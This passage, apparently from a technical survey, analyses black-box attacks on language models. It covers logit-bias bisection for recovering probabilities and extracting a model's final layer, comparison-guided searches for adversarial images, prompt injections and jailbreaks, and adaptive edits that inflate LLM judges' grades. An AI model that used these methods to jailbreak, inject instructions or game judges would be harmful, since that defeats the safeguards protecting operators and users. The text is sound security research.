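She needs log₂(R/p) queries, rounded up, where R is the initial range and p is the precision she wants. With a range of 200 and a precision of 0.01, log₂ 20,000 is about 14.3, so she needs 15 queries. After the fifteenth, the remaining range is about 0.006 wide. Each further query halves that range, whereas halving the error by averaging would take four times as many queries.

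Bisection is efficient because the attacker can choose each query so that both answers are equally likely, which makes each comparison yield one bit, the most it can. If the comparisons are sometimes wrong, a single early error can leave her searching the wrong half of the range. She then has to repeat queries or use a noisy binary search such as Gretta and Price's.

### Token probabilities and logit bias

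Some language model services have offered this kind of offset as a normal feature. A parameter called logit bias lets the user add a number to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to keep a word out of the reply. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. In OpenAI's interface, the bias could range from −100 to 100, so a user could offset a gap of up to 200 between two tokens' logits by raising one and lowering the other.

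If the user also sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, the model returns the token with the highest logit after the bias is added. The smallest bias that makes the model return a given token is the gap between that token's original logit and the top token's. If the gap is 4.6, the token is about 1% as likely as the top one, because e^−4.6 ≈ 0.01.

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a procedure for recovering all the probabilities. For each token, the procedure doubles the bias until the token ranks first, then uses bisection to find the smallest bias that puts it there. This takes roughly as many queries as the vocabulary size times the number of bits of precision. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 15 bits, a single position in the text requires 480,000 queries.

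Morris and colleagues wanted the next-token probabilities because these contain traces of the preceding text, including any hidden prompt. They trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities of Llama 2 7B, a now very old open-weight model. It recovered 27% of the test prompts exactly. For the chat version, it recovered 23%, but only 8% and 7% on two sets of prompts unlike the training data. The researchers gave the second model the full probabilities directly, so these results show what an attacker could do after the bisection, without any errors the bisection might introduce.

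### Extracting part of a production model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used recovered logits to extract the final layer of models that OpenAI was selling access to. This layer turns an internal vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. There are many more logits than numbers in the vector, so the logits can't vary independently. Once the attacker has the logits for enough different inputs, any further set is a combination of the earlier ones. The number of inputs this takes gives the length of the vector, known as the model's width. The same logits also give the layer's weights, except for a transformation that the attacker can't determine from the outputs.

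They compared several ways to recover the logits, depending on what the interface showed. A log probability is the logarithm of a token's probability:

| What the interface shows | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of the top five tokens | Raise four tokens at a time into the top five | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Log probability of the top token | Lower one token's logit by 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
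| Chosen token only | Plain bisection | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token only | Search over many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

As the second row shows, an attacker needs little adjustment when the interface also returns a number. Lowering one token's logit by 1 cuts its weight by 63%, which makes every other token slightly more likely. If the lowered token had a 10% probability, the top token's probability rises by about 6.7%. The attacker can measure that rise and calculate the original 10% from it, even though the lowered token never appears in the output.

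In the last row, the attacker gets about five bits from each query, although the interface returns only one token, because she can bring many tokens close to winning at the same time. The returned token is then the best of n candidates, which can carry more information than the result of a pairwise comparison.

Carlini and colleagues used the first method in the table on the production models. Extracting the final layers of ada and babbage, two small OpenAI models, cost $4 and $12. Finding the width of a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200, and they estimated that extracting its full final layer would cost about $2,000. OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed that the widths were correct. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an adjustable bias can expose hidden parameters, but the researchers also had access to log probabilities in the production runs. Without them,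 the attack would cost roughly 10 times as much.

Carlini and colleagues first found the method in 2020, according to their blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. After they disclosed it, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. From March 2024, OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities calculated before the user's bias was applied, which also broke some researchers' legitimate code. This change stops an attacker from seeing how a bias affects the log probabilities, but bisection still works as long as the bias affects which token is chosen, because it needs only that token.

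### One threshold query per input

Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* that some interfaces still offer logit bias, and they use it to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Their method works when a model has to choose between two answers, such as yes and no, and always returns the more likely one.

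The model's answer normally shows only whether S, the hidden probability of "yes", is at least 50%. To test a different threshold t, the user subtracts log(t/(1 − t)) from the logit of "yes". For t = 90%, the user subtracts about 2.2, and if the answer is still "yes", S is at least 90%.

Repeating this with different thresholds would recover S by bisection. Plaud and colleagues show that one query per input is enough if the user wants only a summary over many inputs. If the user picks t at random between 0 and 1 for each input, a model with S = 70% will answer "yes" 70% of the time. The share of "yes" answers over many inputs therefore estimates the average of S, although each answer reveals little about its own input.

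They tested more elaborate versions of this idea on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two question-answering benchmarks and a simulated restricted interface. One threshold query per question measured the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy about as well as four or five queries per question with Carlini and colleagues' approach. In a second test, they used the answers to correct the models' confidence. One query per question achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with the full probabilities, while the older approach needed five or six.

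However, the errors shrink more slowly as the number of questions grows than they would with visible probabilities. Plaud and colleagues had a legitimate purpose and did not test an attack, but an attacker could use the same method to find out which of two styles gets a higher average score from a yes/no judge, without recovering the score of any single text.

An attacker who can't add a numeric offset can still recover a score by choosing among references whose scores are known. For example, a contestant can't add 2.2 points to an essay, but she may have 1,000 old essays whose grades she knows. If the judge agrees to compare her draft with any of them, she can start with the middle-ranked essay, halve the remaining range after each answer, and find her draft's place in about 10 comparisons. The precision of the result is limited by the judge's consistency and the gaps between the old grades.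 If she could compare her draft with only one fixed essay, she would learn only whether it is better or worse than that essay.

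## Models that compare attack inputs when asked

The searches in the previous section need a system that ranks candidates by the attacker's criterion, and a chatbot's refusals don't provide that ranking. Zhang and colleagues show the target model two candidate inputs and ask which is closer to the attacker's goal, and many models answer. The answers are ordinary text, so the attack works even on services that return no scores.

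They used it to try to get models to misidentify images, obey instructions hidden in documents, and answer harmful requests. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### A photo of a fish

The image attack starts with a photo that the model identifies correctly, such as a fish in a net. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 32/255, about an eighth of the full range. This is two and a half times the limit in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, and some of the changes are easy to see. The attacker uses a form of hill climbing, making random changes such as adding a coloured shape. The aim is to stop the model recognising the fish, so after each comparison the attacker also asks the model what the image shows, and stops if the answer is wrong.

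In one published run, the first change put a purple square over the middle of the fish, and the model picked the new version. The search kept four of the first six changes. By the end, the model mistook the fish for part of a human body.

Zhang and colleagues used 57 images and allowed 1,000 queries for each. An attack succeeded if the model answered the ordinary question incorrectly, regardless of its answers in the comparisons. Attacks that started from unaltered photos succeeded about 5% to 50% of the time, depending on the model.

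An attacker can also start from an image that already fools other models. Zhang and colleagues made such images with three versions of CLIP, an open image model whose gradients anyone can calculate. Against Llama 3.2 11B, comparisons alone succeeded on 26.3% of images, and the CLIP images alone on 57.9%. Refining the CLIP images with comparisons raised success to 71.9%.

A harder version of the attack requires the model to identify one particular wrong object in the image. Comparisons didn't work for this on the Qwen and Llama models, which couldn't identify which image was closer to the goal. On GPT-5 mini, comparisons raised the success rate from 70.1% to 79.0%.

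### Why ratings fail and comparisons work

When Zhang and colleagues asked a vision model for ratings, it almost always gave 0, 5 or 95. Suppose an edit lowers the model's underlying confidence that it sees a fish from 96% to 95.5%. The rating is likely to be 95 both times, so the attacker discards a useful edit. When the model sees both images together, it only has to judge which one looks more like a fish. Its choices did track its logits, which the attacker never saw.

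Newer models' ratings also cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For each model, three values made up between 78% and 92% of the ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions, and only 79% of those answers were right. Depending on the model, each rating carried at most 0.95 to 1.88 bits of information, out of a possible 6.66, which is little more than a single comparison provides. Much of the variation in ratings probably came from differences between the questions, so ratings of two nearly identical images would vary even less.

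Comparisons don't always have such a large advantage. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, asked five models which of two questions they were more confident of having answered correctly, then turned the results into scores with methods used to rank chess players. These scores identified trustworthy answers better than direct ratings did, but only by 3.5% on average. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, combining repeated ratings worked slightly better than comparing. The questions differed a lot, so even coarse ratings could separate many of them. Coarse ratings are least useful when candidates differ by one small edit, as an attacker's do.

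Some comparison errors set the attacker back more than others. If the model misses an improvement, she keeps her current image and wastes one query, but if it picks a worse image, she also ends up further from her goal. Suppose, for simplicity, that every change moves the image one step towards the goal or one step away, and that half of all changes are good. If the model accepts a share a of the good changes and a share b of the bad ones, average progress per query is (a − b)/2 steps. With a model that misses half the good changes but never accepts a bad one, the attacker therefore needs twice as many queries as she would with a model that made no errors.

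Later in a search, helpful changes become rarer and wrong acceptances do more damage. If only one change in 20 helps and the model accepts half of the helpful ones, the search moves forward only if the model accepts fewer than about 2.6% of the bad ones. The attacker can limit the damage by saving earlier versions and testing them with the ordinary question. Zhang and colleagues also kept track of the best candidate and checked it directly.

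### An earlier attack that used ratings

Eight months before Zhang and colleagues' paper, *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) used a model's stated confidence to guide an attack. The attack targeted two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, as they classified short texts. It replaced up to five words with synonyms and kept each replacement that lowered the model's confidence in the right label. It succeeded if the label changed and the text's meaning stayed close to the original by an automatic measure.

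They had the model list up to 20 guesses at the label, each with one of five confidence levels, instead of asking for one number. They then combined the guesses, weighted by confidence, into a single probability. Changing one guess or confidence level moves this probability slightly, so the attacker gets a fairly fine score from many coarse answers. That may be why ratings worked here and failed for Zhang and colleagues. Another possible reason is that replacing a word affects a small text classifier more than a faint shape affects an image model.

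The table below shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The second column is how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one (chance is 50%). The third is the better result from two search attacks that used only the label.

| Task | Right answer got higher confidence | Success with labels only | Success with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 97% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| News topics | 93% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
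| Yes/no questions needing several steps | 66% | 29.7% | 45.7% |

Stated confidence beat label-only feedback on every task, including when the model was Mistral 7B. On film reviews, a successful attack took about 26 queries, compared with 83 for the rival attack in the table. Part of the difference arises because the rival attack starts with a heavily altered text and uses further queries to restore its meaning.

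The attack succeeded most often where the model's confidence was least informative. Mistral 7B's results fell in the same order. Llama 3 8B was right on only about 60% of the yes/no questions, so replacing a word or two with synonyms could probably overturn many of its correct answers. The attack's success seems to have depended more on how easily a change to the input could flip the answer than on how informative the model's reported confidence was.

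### What hiding the scores achieves

Some services show log-probabilities and others withhold them, partly to make attacks harder. Zhang and colleagues tested whether comparisons could replace them in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. The model's task was to summarise or translate a document, or to review code or a CV, and the hidden text told it to do something else, such as reveal private data. The attack succeeded if the model did so. There were 56 cases:

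| Model | Before the search | Guided by log-probabilities | Guided by comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | Not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | Not available | 62.5% |

For GPT-4o, the two kinds of feedback differ by one case. For Llama, they differ by about seven, which could be chance. (Llama's first two percentages fit 57 cases rather than 56, so the three may not cover exactly the same cases.) An operator who hid GPT-4o's log-probabilities but let the model answer comparisons would have gained no measurable protection against this attack. Anthropic's models didn't offer log-probabilities, and comparisons still roughly doubled the success rate on both.

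Comparisons can sometimes guide an attack better than log-probabilities, even though log-probabilities are far more precise. Log-probabilities apply to particular words, so the attacker has to choose a word that stands for success. If that word is a poor stand-in, the search can favor the wrong inputs, however precisely its probability is measured. With comparisons, the attacker can instead ask the model directly which input comes closer to success.

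The comparisons in this experiment showed the model the whole prompt, including the user's request and the surrounding document. An outsider who plants text on a web page often can't know what else the prompt will contain, including any protective instructions from the operator. She would have to guess at the full prompt when developing the attack, so the success rates in the table are probably higher than she could expect.

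Hiding scores made a much bigger difference for images. The search fooled the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision model, on 96.5% of images when it used log-probabilities, but on only 21.0% when it used comparisons.

### Jailbreaks

In the jailbreak test, the attacker searched for a string of text that, added to a harmful request, would get the model to answer it. The comparison asked which of two versions the model was more likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues used 50 harmful requests and allowed 200 queries for each:

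| Model | Before the search | Guided by log-probabilities | Guided by comparisons | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% | 79.3 |

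The paper's text describes the success rates as near-perfect, at least 98%, "for all models", but in its table the attack worked on only 40% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, the newest model listed. The average of 79.3 queries also seems to leave out failed attempts. If the 60% that failed had each used all 200 queries, the average would be at least 120.

The searches in the table started from texts that earlier researchers had written to suit particular models. When the searches started from random text instead, the attack still always succeeded against Llama 3.1 70B, and the average number of queries rose only slightly, from 15.2 to 16.6. Against Claude Sonnet 3.5, the success rate fell from 100% to 78%, and the average number of queries rose from 12.5 to 27.9.

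The results for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini are weak evidence that comparisons guided the search. GPT-4 Turbo answered 54% of the requests before the search began. If every new variation had an independent 54% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 99% of the time without any feedback. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but only a search that kept changes at random could show how much lower. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with no search and with a search that used log-probabilities, and neither comparison shows this. The results for Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Sonnet 3.5 are more convincing, because the starting text worked on none of the 50 requests.

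GPT-4.1 mini is the clearest case of log-probabilities misleading a search. The log-probability search tried to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this attempt triggered the model's defences, while a request to compare two prompts looked harmless.

### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that "model capability improvements directly enhance vulnerability". Their reasoning is that better models are more accurate about their own confidence and so give the attacker better directions. The image results offer some support:

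| Model | Guided by comparisons | Guided by log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 5.3% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.4% | 82.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | Not available |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | Not available |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | Not available |

Success with comparisons rises steeply with size among the Qwen models, but the smallest Claude model, Haiku 3.5, was the easiest to fool. The attack worked on 26 of the 57 images with Haiku 3.5 and on only eight with Sonnet 3.7, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Opus 4 fell in between.

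The results with log-probabilities help explain the Qwen results. With log-probabilities, the search fooled the smallest model, 3B, on 93.0% of images and the largest on 82.5%. Images that would fool the 3B model were therefore easy to find, but the model's own comparisons were a poor guide to them. The larger Qwen models gave more useful comparisons and were, if anything, slightly harder to fool when the search used log-probabilities. The drop with log-probabilities was larger for Llama 3.2, from 45.6% for the 11B model to 10.5% for the 90B model, even though Zhang and colleagues found the 90B model more vulnerable to comparisons.

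The claim is right that a model must be able to compare two inputs for this attack to work. Among models that can, the results are mixed. In the jailbreak test, the success rate fell from 100% on Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 40% on Claude Sonnet 4. In the prompt injection test, it was higher on GPT-4o mini than on GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o mini had extra protective instructions. Formento and colleagues found that GPT-4o was both better at stating its confidence and harder to fool than the small models they attacked.

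Studies of other attacks also don't find that more capable models are easier to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested text-only Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The larger models were much more resistant to greedy coordinate gradient, the attack that Kaneko and Baldwin adapted, but nearly as vulnerable as the smaller ones to jailbreaks that take little compute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyzed a public competition to attack AI agents and reported "minimal to no consistent correlation" between a model's capability and its vulnerability. In a second public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts to get 13 models to follow and conceal planted instructions. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a model's family and training mattered more than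 its capability.

None of these studies used the target's own comparisons, so they can't rule out the narrower claim that capability helps this one attack. But they suggest that developers can make models both more capable and harder to attack, and Claude Sonnet 4's result is consistent with that.

### Position bias and refusals

The smallest Qwen model could not guide the attack because it always picked the first image, even after Zhang and colleagues swapped the two. With such a model, an attacker who always shows the current best image first will reject every change and make no progress, while one who shuffles the order will accept changes at random.

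Many models have a weaker form of this bias. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen vision model chose the best image for each of 300 prompts, usually from a set of four. It picked the first image 44.8% of the time, compared with the 27.8% expected from an even spread. On 54% of the prompts, its choice changed with the order of the images. Replacing the images' letter labels with arbitrary codes made the bias worse.

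The model made the same choice in every order on 46% of the prompts, and its advantage over a random pick was more than twice as large on those prompts as on the full set. An attacker could apply the same filter by asking each question in both orders and accepting a change only if it wins both times. This doubles the queries per change and discards many real improvements, but it also lets through fewer bad changes, which harm a search more than missed improvements do.

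Asking twice doesn't help if the model refuses to compare the prompts, as GPT-4o mini consistently did in the jailbreak test. Its refusals gave the attacker no feedback to use. GPT-4o mini isn't among the six models in the jailbreak results, so those success rates leave out at least one model on which the attack failed.

The same model compared documents containing hidden instructions, and that attack had an 87.5% success rate. The model's refusals seem to have depended on how harmful the candidates looked, and a hidden instruction to send an email looks much like ordinary text. Refusals may also have contributed to the low success rate on Claude Sonnet 4, but poor comparisons or stronger defences would also lower the rate, and the cause can't be identified from the rate alone.

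### Tests on newer models

The newest models Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on were GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. No one appears to have published a test of the attack on models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether current models would compare attack inputs, and how accurately they would do it.

The closest test on newer models used descriptions instead of comparisons. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) covered parts of an image, asked the target what it saw, and used the changes in its answers to map the regions that most affected its interpretation. They then used the gradients of eight open image encoders to alter those regions so that the target would describe a different, chosen image. Each pixel could change by half as much as in Zhang and colleagues' test. An attack succeeded if an automatic comparison of the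 descriptions of the altered and chosen images scored at least 0.3 out of 1.

With 121 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 97% of 100 image pairs for GPT-5, 85% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When an open model, Qwen3-VL, supplied the descriptions and the attackers never queried the target, the rates were still 93%, 81% and 64%. With only 100 pairs, differences this small could be due to chance. Without any map, success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 19%, so most of the attack's success on that model depended on the map, but which model supplied the map hardly mattered. Training a target to withhold this kind of feedback would do little against an attacker who has a good substitute model.

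Recent work on prompt injection also gets its feedback from a separate judge instead of the target. *AutoPI* (2026) attacked Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.6-35B with searches that made hundreds of attempts per scenario. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, wrote and judged the attempts against both targets. A separate judge has no access to the target's internal confidence, but it still answers when the target refuses to compare attacks. Before any search, the starting attack worked in 4.1% of scenarios on Haiku 5.5 and 10.4% on Qwen3.6-35B. The searches did not cover the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because of the cost.

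## Language models that judge answers

Some attacks fool a judge without using its grades, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that the grades leak useful information.

### Fixed tricks and adaptive attacks

A fixed trick is a piece of text that works on many answers without adjustment. Al Masoud and colleagues describe several in their survey of attacks on judges. In one study, researchers submitted a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase instead of an answer, and some judges marked it correct 80–90% of the time. In another, researchers used a small open model to find phrases of as few as four words that raised the grades larger models gave to almost any text.

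More elaborate attacks can also work without the judge's feedback. JudgeDeceiver, which the survey also covers, uses the gradients of an open model to compute text that makes a judge prefer the attacker's answer. Text computed on Llama 3 8B fooled Claude 3 Sonnet 88% of the time and GPT-4 79% of the time. Hiding or rounding those two models' verdicts would not have stopped the attack, because it didn't use them.

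An adaptive attack uses the judge's verdicts to choose the next attempt or to decide which attempts to keep. The right control is therefore a set of similar edits made without using those verdicts.

### How BITE works

*Turning Bias into Bugs*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests an adaptive attack called BITE. The attacker starts with a question and a competent answer, and has 25 rounds to raise the grade. In each round, she does the following:

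1. Pick an answer at random from a pool of up to three, which at first holds only the original.
2. Choose one of eight edits.
3. Have a small language model make the edit.
4. Submit the result to the judge. The reward is the new grade minus the grade of the answer picked in step 1.
5. Use the reward to update the estimated value of that edit.
6. Add the new answer to the pool, and drop the lowest-graded answer if there are now more than three.

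The eight edits lengthen an answer, make it more cheerful, add formatting, add emoji, add a loosely related aside, turn the answer into structured data, cite an invented book, or claim that other people approve of it. The paper describes them all as preserving the meaning, but the last two add false claims. GPT-5 rated how well each edit preserved the meaning on a scale from −1 to 1. The invented citation scored only 0.717, while most of the others scored at least 0.94.

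Choosing an edit is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines and doesn't know which pays best. If she always plays the one with the best record so far, she may miss a better one that she has barely tried. One solution is to add a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's estimated payoff and play the machine with the highest total. A machine's bonus shrinks each time she plays it.

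BITE uses a version called LinUCB, in which the best choice can depend on the text. A separate model turns the question and the current answer into a list of numbers, x. The attacker then picks the edit b with the highest value of:

xᵀθ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x)

The first term is the predicted change in the grade, with weights θ_b estimated from past rewards. The matrix A_b records the texts on which she has already tried the edit, so the second term is large for edits she has rarely tried on similar texts. The constant α sets how much she explores.

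Suppose there are only two edits, α is 1 and every text gives x = 1. An edit tried n times with a total reward of R then has the value R/(n + 1) + 1/√(n + 1). If the first edit has gained 1.2 points in three tries, its value is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The second, still untried, has a value of 1, so she tries it. If it lowers the grade by 0.2, its value drops to about 0.61 and she returns to the first.

With eight edits and 25 rounds, she can try each edit only about three times, which leaves little chance to learn which work best. The paper proves an upper limit on how many points the rule can lose by choosing worse edits than the best one, but the limit is too high to be useful here. Its main term is about 15,000 points, ignoring constants, while the rule can't lose more than 200 points over 25 rounds graded on a 9-point scale.

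### Results on five judges

The researchers tested BITE on o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, all from 2025 or earlier. They report average gains ranging from 1.35 points for Llama to 2.01 for Qwen on a 9-point scale. These averages seem to include pairwise tests, which use shorter scales. When the judges graded single answers, the average gain was 2.2 points on AlpacaEval and 2.4 on Arena-Hard, two chatbot benchmarks.

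In the pairwise tests, the judge compared the edited answer with a fixed one from GPT-4o, in both orders. On AlpacaEval, where a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, the average score rose from −0.83 to 0.27. If there were no ties, the attacker's win rate rose from about 9% to about 63%.

Any rise in the grade counts as a success, and judges' scores vary randomly (*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, 2026), so an attack can succeed by chance. If re-grading an unchanged answer gives a higher grade 10% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 25 independent re-grades will beat the original. In Hatzel and colleagues' control, 27% of the unedited papers got a higher score.

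Chance can also account for a large gain. If grades vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 25 grades will be about one point above average. That gain would disappear if the judge graded the winning answer again. But some judges give identical text the same grade every time, while their grades change unpredictably with trivial edits. With such a judge, the attacker could submit the highest-graded version and keep the gain.

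### How much of the gain depended on feedback

Two of the paper's controls help to separate the causes. In one, a language model rewrote the answer once for clarity, without any feedback. In the other, the attacker chose edits at random but still used the grades to decide which answers to keep. The table shows the average gain in points:

| Questions | One rewrite | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|
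| AlpacaEval, factual | 1.38 | 2.73 | 2.85 |
| AlpacaEval, open-ended | 0.90 | 1.81 | 1.85 |
| Arena-Hard, factual | 2.17 | 3.70 | 3.82 |
| Arena-Hard, open-ended | 1.25 | 2.18 | 2.27 |

A single rewrite achieved about half of BITE's gain, and it may have made some answers better. Random edits achieved 96–98% of it, so the learned rule added almost nothing. Feedback was useful mostly for choosing which answers to keep. The other half of the gain came from feedback, chance and the edits themselves, and these controls can't separate their effects.

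The researchers also tried BITE on an automated paper-review benchmark:

| Judge | Original grade | Random edits | BITE | Share of gain from random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 7.31 | 7.63 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 7.18 | 7.44 | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.34 | 8.38 | 92% |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.67 | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.43 | 6.50 | 86% |

With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, random edits raised the grade by 1.64 points, or 84% of BITE's 1.96-point gain. Selecting the highest grade could account for at most that 84%, which also includes any effect the edits had on the average grade. Isolating the effect of selection would require grading the unchanged text 25 times and keeping the highest grade, and the researchers report no such test. On three of the five judges, BITE gained less than half a point in total.

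The comparison with fixed tricks has the same problem. On the chatbot benchmarks, prompt injections raised grades by 0.4 to 1.3 points, and BITE raised them more with every judge. But each injection was tried only once, while BITE kept the best of 25 attempts.

### A search that re-tests its results

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, does more to rule out successes due to chance. The researchers attacked Jev, a model that returns a probability, a choice or a level instead of text. Web services use it to screen messages and make other automatic decisions. In most of the attacks, a language model proposed 24 edits at a time and saw how far each had moved Jev's answer before proposing more. After the search, the researchers sent the final version three more times and counted a success only if Jev was wrong at least twice. They attacked only questions that Jev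 had answered correctly, and when they repeated those questions unchanged, 0.17% of its answers were wrong.

In a sample of 465 cases, the first proposal alone changed 13.1% of correct decisions into wrong ones. Searches that stopped within 24 queries succeeded in 29.0% of cases, and the full search succeeded in 43.2%. Roughly half of the increase therefore came from picking the best of a first batch, before the proposing model had seen any results. The rest came from later rounds, in which the attacker had more attempts and feedback to guide them. Hu and colleagues did not test the same number of attempts without feedback, so they can't say how much each contributed.

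This is good evidence that access to Jev's answers makes an attack much more effective, at least when those answers include exact probabilities. The type of edit also mattered. With the full search, replacing words with synonyms changed only 9.1% of decisions, while adding a flawed argument for a wrong answer changed 77.2%.

### Fixed attacks that beat optimised ones

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite result. Its test framework, RobustJudge, applies eight fixed attacks and seven optimised ones to judges grading deliberately poor answers. The strongest attack on all four judges in the main test was a fixed one combining several known tricks. Its success rate was 94.6% when the judges graded one answer and 51.1% when they compared it with a good reference answer.

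The result doesn't show that feedback is useless. Only three of the seven optimised attacks used a judge's feedback without access to the judge's internals. When the search used a model other than the target, the researchers simply transferred the finished attack to the target. They also limited every search to a fixed budget.

Both success rates are also hard to interpret. For single grades, Li and colleagues subtract the change in the answer's measured quality from the change in its grade and count any positive result as a success. An attack therefore counts as a success if it makes the answer worse and leaves the grade unchanged. For comparisons, they count how often the judge fails to pick the reference, averaged over both orders of the two answers. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 50% without any attack.

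They also tested PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud. Fixed attacks barely moved its scores, and a search guided by the scores produced no stable gain. In a test on only one optimised answer, adding irrelevant text moved the overall score between about 4 and 8 out of 10, depending on the length of the text. On a second version of the service, the score fell to about 1 at some lengths. Since longer text could raise or lower the score, an attacker would need to see the scores to find a length that worked.

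### The judge's instructions and the task

The same attack can work on one judge and fail on another with the same instructions. Li and colleagues tried four prompt templates for judging translations. Three are in common use, and they built the fourth to resist attacks. The table shows how often one fixed attack made each judge fail to pick the reference:

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Built to resist attacks |
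|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

No template was safest for every judge. Li and colleagues' own template did worst on OpenChat 3.5, although they say it consistently beats the others. They had tuned it on that model against this attack, using one of the six language pairs in the test. An operator who changes the model behind a judge would therefore need to retest the template.

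Across three attacks and four judges, the failure rate was 74.0% for summaries of code and 69.6% for summaries of text, but about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual recall. Summaries have no single correct answer, so a judge has less to check them against. The rate also varied widely between judges. On mathematics, it was 6.8% for Qwen2.5 7B and 60.0% for Mistral 7B.

### Do attacks transfer between judges?

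In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, the researchers submitted answers that had succeeded on one judge to the others. Success rates were low, although answers tuned to Qwen3-235B worked relatively well on other judges. Qwen3-235B resisted answers tuned to other judges. All five judges tended to reward length and italics, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B also favored special characters, which o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 marked down.

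The low rates may partly reflect luck with the original judge. The paper includes only attacks that succeeded against that judge, so it sets each judge's success rate on its own attacks at 100%. Some of those answers might have failed if the same judge had graded them again.

Other kinds of attack transfer better. Hu and colleagues sent the edits they had found on Jev to eight open models without further search. The edits changed 34.0% to 51.7% of those models' correct decisions, compared with 46.3% on Jev. Arguments and planted instructions caused most of the changes on all eight. JudgeDeceiver's high success rates on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 fit the same pattern.

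Keeping a judge's identity secret should therefore help against edits tuned to its stylistic preferences, but much less against bad arguments and planted instructions. Secrecy matters most when the judge is a publicly available model, because an attacker who identifies it can use her own copy to search for effective attacks. If the operator has trained a private judge, an attacker can learn its particular preferences only from its answers, so limiting access to those answers offers more protection than hiding the judge's identity.

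An attacker who has the right model may still lack the exact prompt. BITE tested a judge that switched at random between three paraphrases of its instructions, and the average gain fell from 3.11 to 1.77 points. This suggests that some of the gain depended on the exact wording, although the switching also made the feedback noisier.

### Why style control failed

A common defence against style bias is to estimate how much features such as length and headings contribute to a grade, then subtract that amount. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, this barely changed the results. On AlpacaEval, BITE's answers averaged 8.55 before the correction and 8.57 after it. A more flexible correction with 18 features gave 8.48.

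The researchers conclude that BITE exploits subtler preferences than the correction can capture. The correction would also not remove grades that are high by chance, since no stylistic feature predicts them.

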